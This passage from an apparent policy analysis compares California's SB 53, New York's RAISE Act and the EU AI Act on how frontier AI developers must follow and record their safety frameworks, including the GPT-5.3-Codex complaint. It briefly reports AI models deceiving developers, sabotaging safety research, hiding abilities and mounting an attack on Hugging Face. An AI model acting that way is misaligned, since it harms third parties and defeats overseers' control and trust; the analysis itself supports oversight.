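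This gives Larch's lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called the bill "a light-touch approach", and the phrase fits the final act too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the approach, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and that rules written too early could entrench bad policies. In return, they want government bodies to verify what the companies claim. That is a reasonable bargain, but verification is difficult if the company never had to write down its launch decisions.

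The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Larch could therefore leave out its rules on chatbots that insult or flatter users, and breaking those rules would not violate SB 53.

A company has some choice over which of its documents becomes binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Departing from the voluntary policy would violate SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

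SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A report published three weeks after launch, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be late if the model was above the threshold, and calling the model "experimental" would not in itself change that. But the report doesn't have to include the date of the launch decision or the names of the people who made it.

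The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it might cover a chief executive who falsely tells directors that a safety panel has approved a model, though a court could read it more narrowly.

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with California's in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, while California's law uses the word "approaches". New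 York might therefore have a better case against a framework that barely describes the launch decision. Illinois has also enacted a law built around safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard. An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

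### What developers have to keep

California's only explicit rule on keeping documents applies only to redacted material. A developer may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, if Larch blacks out a paragraph about its panel's decision, it has to keep the original paragraph. The rule doesn't apply if nobody at Larch wrote the decision down.

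SB 53 doesn't set up routine inspections either. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments, but it would not normally see a launch approval. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can compel a developer to hand over records, but only if they exist, and the attorney general first needs some reason to issue one.

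New York copied the five-year rule. It is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could arguably use this power to make developers report each launch and the date it was approved, but the act doesn't require it to.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation ready for the Commission.

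The EU act does not require a company to follow its own framework, but companies can commit to doing so by signing the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is also a way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the European market. In the report they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead.

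Signatories also agree to keep their documentation of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office. A launch decision is surely one of these. A signatory that launched a model in Europe but couldn't produce a record of that decision would have to explain why. But the code does not require a deployment log, so the AI Office could still miss a launch that nobody had decided to make.

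| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Only if it signed the code |
| Written launch decision | Not required | Not required | Signatories explain the decision and keep track of it |
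| Deployment log | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Retention | Five years, for redacted text | Five years, for redacted text | Ten years, for signatories' test and safeguard documents |
| Who can demand records | Attorney general, in an investigation | Attorney general, in an investigation; the new office, if it makes rules | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

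For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent penalty would be $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A $1 million penalty alone will not persuade such a company to delay an important model, but bad publicity or the prospect of having to hand over internal messages in a lawsuit might.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards that the framework required.

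Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment.

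OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model's high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model.

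The dispute is over whether OpenAI applied the rule it had published. Nobody has alleged that the company skipped its internal safety review. OpenAI said the model went through its full testing and governance process, and that the Safety Advisory Group was among the experts who judged the model's autonomy.

OpenAI's reading is open to doubt because the company published its clarification only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. If the Safety Advisory Group had understood the rule this way for months, its earlier decisions would show it, and OpenAI would look only careless in its drafting. If the reading first appeared in the week of the launch, it was closer to a change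 to the rule. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The factual basis for OpenAI's defence is also uncertain. The company has said it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on tests that it believes can serve as a substitute. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the new model reached the High threshold for hacking, but it treated the model as High anyway. It did not take the same precaution on autonomy, although it was also unsure about that.

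Good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, so it would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading people about its compliance, but it does not cover the duty to comply with the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and might give weight to OpenAI's reading of its own rule. The Midas Project seems to have the better argument about the wording, mainly because OpenAI concedes that the wording needed clarifying.

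The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has since announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. It did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over cybersecurity incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

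Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." The law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it. The case suggests that a rule can be hard to enforce when the accused company wrote it and interprets it.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

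The wording of the frameworks matters a great deal because the state laws enforce whatever a company has written. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most in who makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. Anthropic's arrangement has the advantage of requiring a second named person to agree.

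OpenAI promised to document the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Anthropic requires written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the two people who make the final decision. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. These documents mostly record the advice. The final decision is a separate record, which is the more important one if an executive overrules the advice.

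OpenAI and Anthropic do more than Google DeepMind to inform their boards. OpenAI lets a committee of its board see the process, and Anthropic shares its decisions with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors. Google DeepMind's framework contains no promise to inform the board of Alphabet, its parent company. Alphabet's directors might want to know about the launch of a model near a critical level, even if they could hardly follow every launch.

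None of the three companies promises to tell the public every time it departs from its framework. Anthropic goes furthest, letting staff report possible violations anonymously and requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board on substantial ones. OpenAI also lets employees raise concerns about violations.

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had not fully met the letter of the earlier version in some instances. In one, it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

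Anthropic's admission was easy to make, since the tests ended only three days late and nobody had been hurt. But Anthropic could make it only because it had a written deadline, a record of when the tests ended and someone who compared the two. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have published a similar admission about the test in India, which was a more serious lapse.

A company can also avoid departing from its rules by changing them. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. If Larch changed the framework it had published under SB 53, it would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore drop its panel, launch a model the next day, and tell the public four weeks later. The safety report due at launch might reveal the change to someone who compared it closely with the old framework.

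### Small tests, partners and internal use

California and New York both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Neither state's law exempts small launches, so a trial with 500 customers can count.

There is an exception when the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. It plainly covers a security company that a developer hires to attack an unreleased model. It is less clear whether it covers people who are using a search engine and don't know they are evaluating anything. A developer could say it was collecting their reactions to improve the model, but that is true of nearly every product launch. Accepting that argument would exempt much of what the rule covers, so courts would probably look at how the developer used the results and what it told the participants.

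Under the definition, a developer deploys a model when it hands the model to another company to build into a product, even before any customer sees it. The developer's duties would then begin with the transfer, when it has the most control. The partner may have no duties, because both acts regulate companies that have trained frontier models, and the framework applies to a company's own models. A search company that only runs someone else's model could launch it without breaking either act, whatever it had agreed with the developer.

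A one-country test like Bing's could violate California's SB 53 if the model was large enough to be covered, which GPT-4 probably was not. If the developer's framework required a panel's approval before deployment, giving a covered model to a partner for live users without that approval would be a violation, unless the test was mainly an evaluation. The act has no clause limiting it to users in California, though a court might have to decide whether it reaches a trial in India. New York's act would apply only if someone was also developing, deploying or operating the model in New York, and the EU's only once the model was on the European market.

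No safety report is due until a model is deployed, but in both states a company's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". A company that skips its own review before giving a powerful model to thousands of employees may therefore be in violation. Companies must also send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, but the public doesn't see these summaries. The EU's rules mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, although signatories of the code agree to assess risks during development too.

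The Hugging Face attack gave this question practical importance because the models involved were still inside OpenAI. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that an internal model appeared to have met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires OpenAI to have certain safeguards in place before continuing development. Johnston agreed. If they are right, OpenAI may have broken a published rule without launching a model.

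*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The act's list of reportable incidents helps to explain why. Most involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could easily fall outside all of these. Developers must still follow their frameworks, but because of this gap, officials may not hear about a failure until much later.

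### Protection for employees who report a bypass

An employee is still most likely to notice a missing approval. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it.

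A covered employee is protected when she reports a developer that she has reasonable cause to believe has violated the act, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. A safety tester who sees that the panel never approved a launch could therefore report the missing approval even if she thought the model was harmless. If the company then dismissed her and she showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

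Large developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report violations anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test because an employee happened to speak to one of them after a meeting. Under this rule they would not have had to rely on a chance conversation, though they might have waited longer, perhaps three months.

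SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition of an eligible whistleblower covers employees with particular duties and doesn't mention contractors. An engineer who runs Bing's experiments would probably not qualify, although he might be the first to see which model was answering users. He would have to rely on an older California law, left in place by SB 53, that protects employees who report legal violations.

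Journalists are not on SB 53's list of people to whom an employee can report. Daniel Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI by the time he described the Indian test to The New York Times, so the act would have done little for him even if it had been in force. Its ban on contracts that silence employees might have helped him while he still worked there, if his job made him a covered employee and he had gone to the authorities.

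New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, which leaves employees with the state's general employment law. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The directive covers more kinds of workers than SB 53 does, including contractors and former employees.

### Proposals to go further

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration already considers SB 53 too weak. On 18 November 2026 it recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The legislature has not passed these proposals.

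Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. OpenAI may have been trying to shape rules that were coming anyway, but its request makes it harder for the industry to argue that the current law is too strict.

No American law yet requires an AI developer to keep a list of its launches. Newsom has, however, signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is apt, except that financial auditors can expect to find a ledger,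 because federal law requires companies listed in the United States to keep accurate books in reasonable detail.
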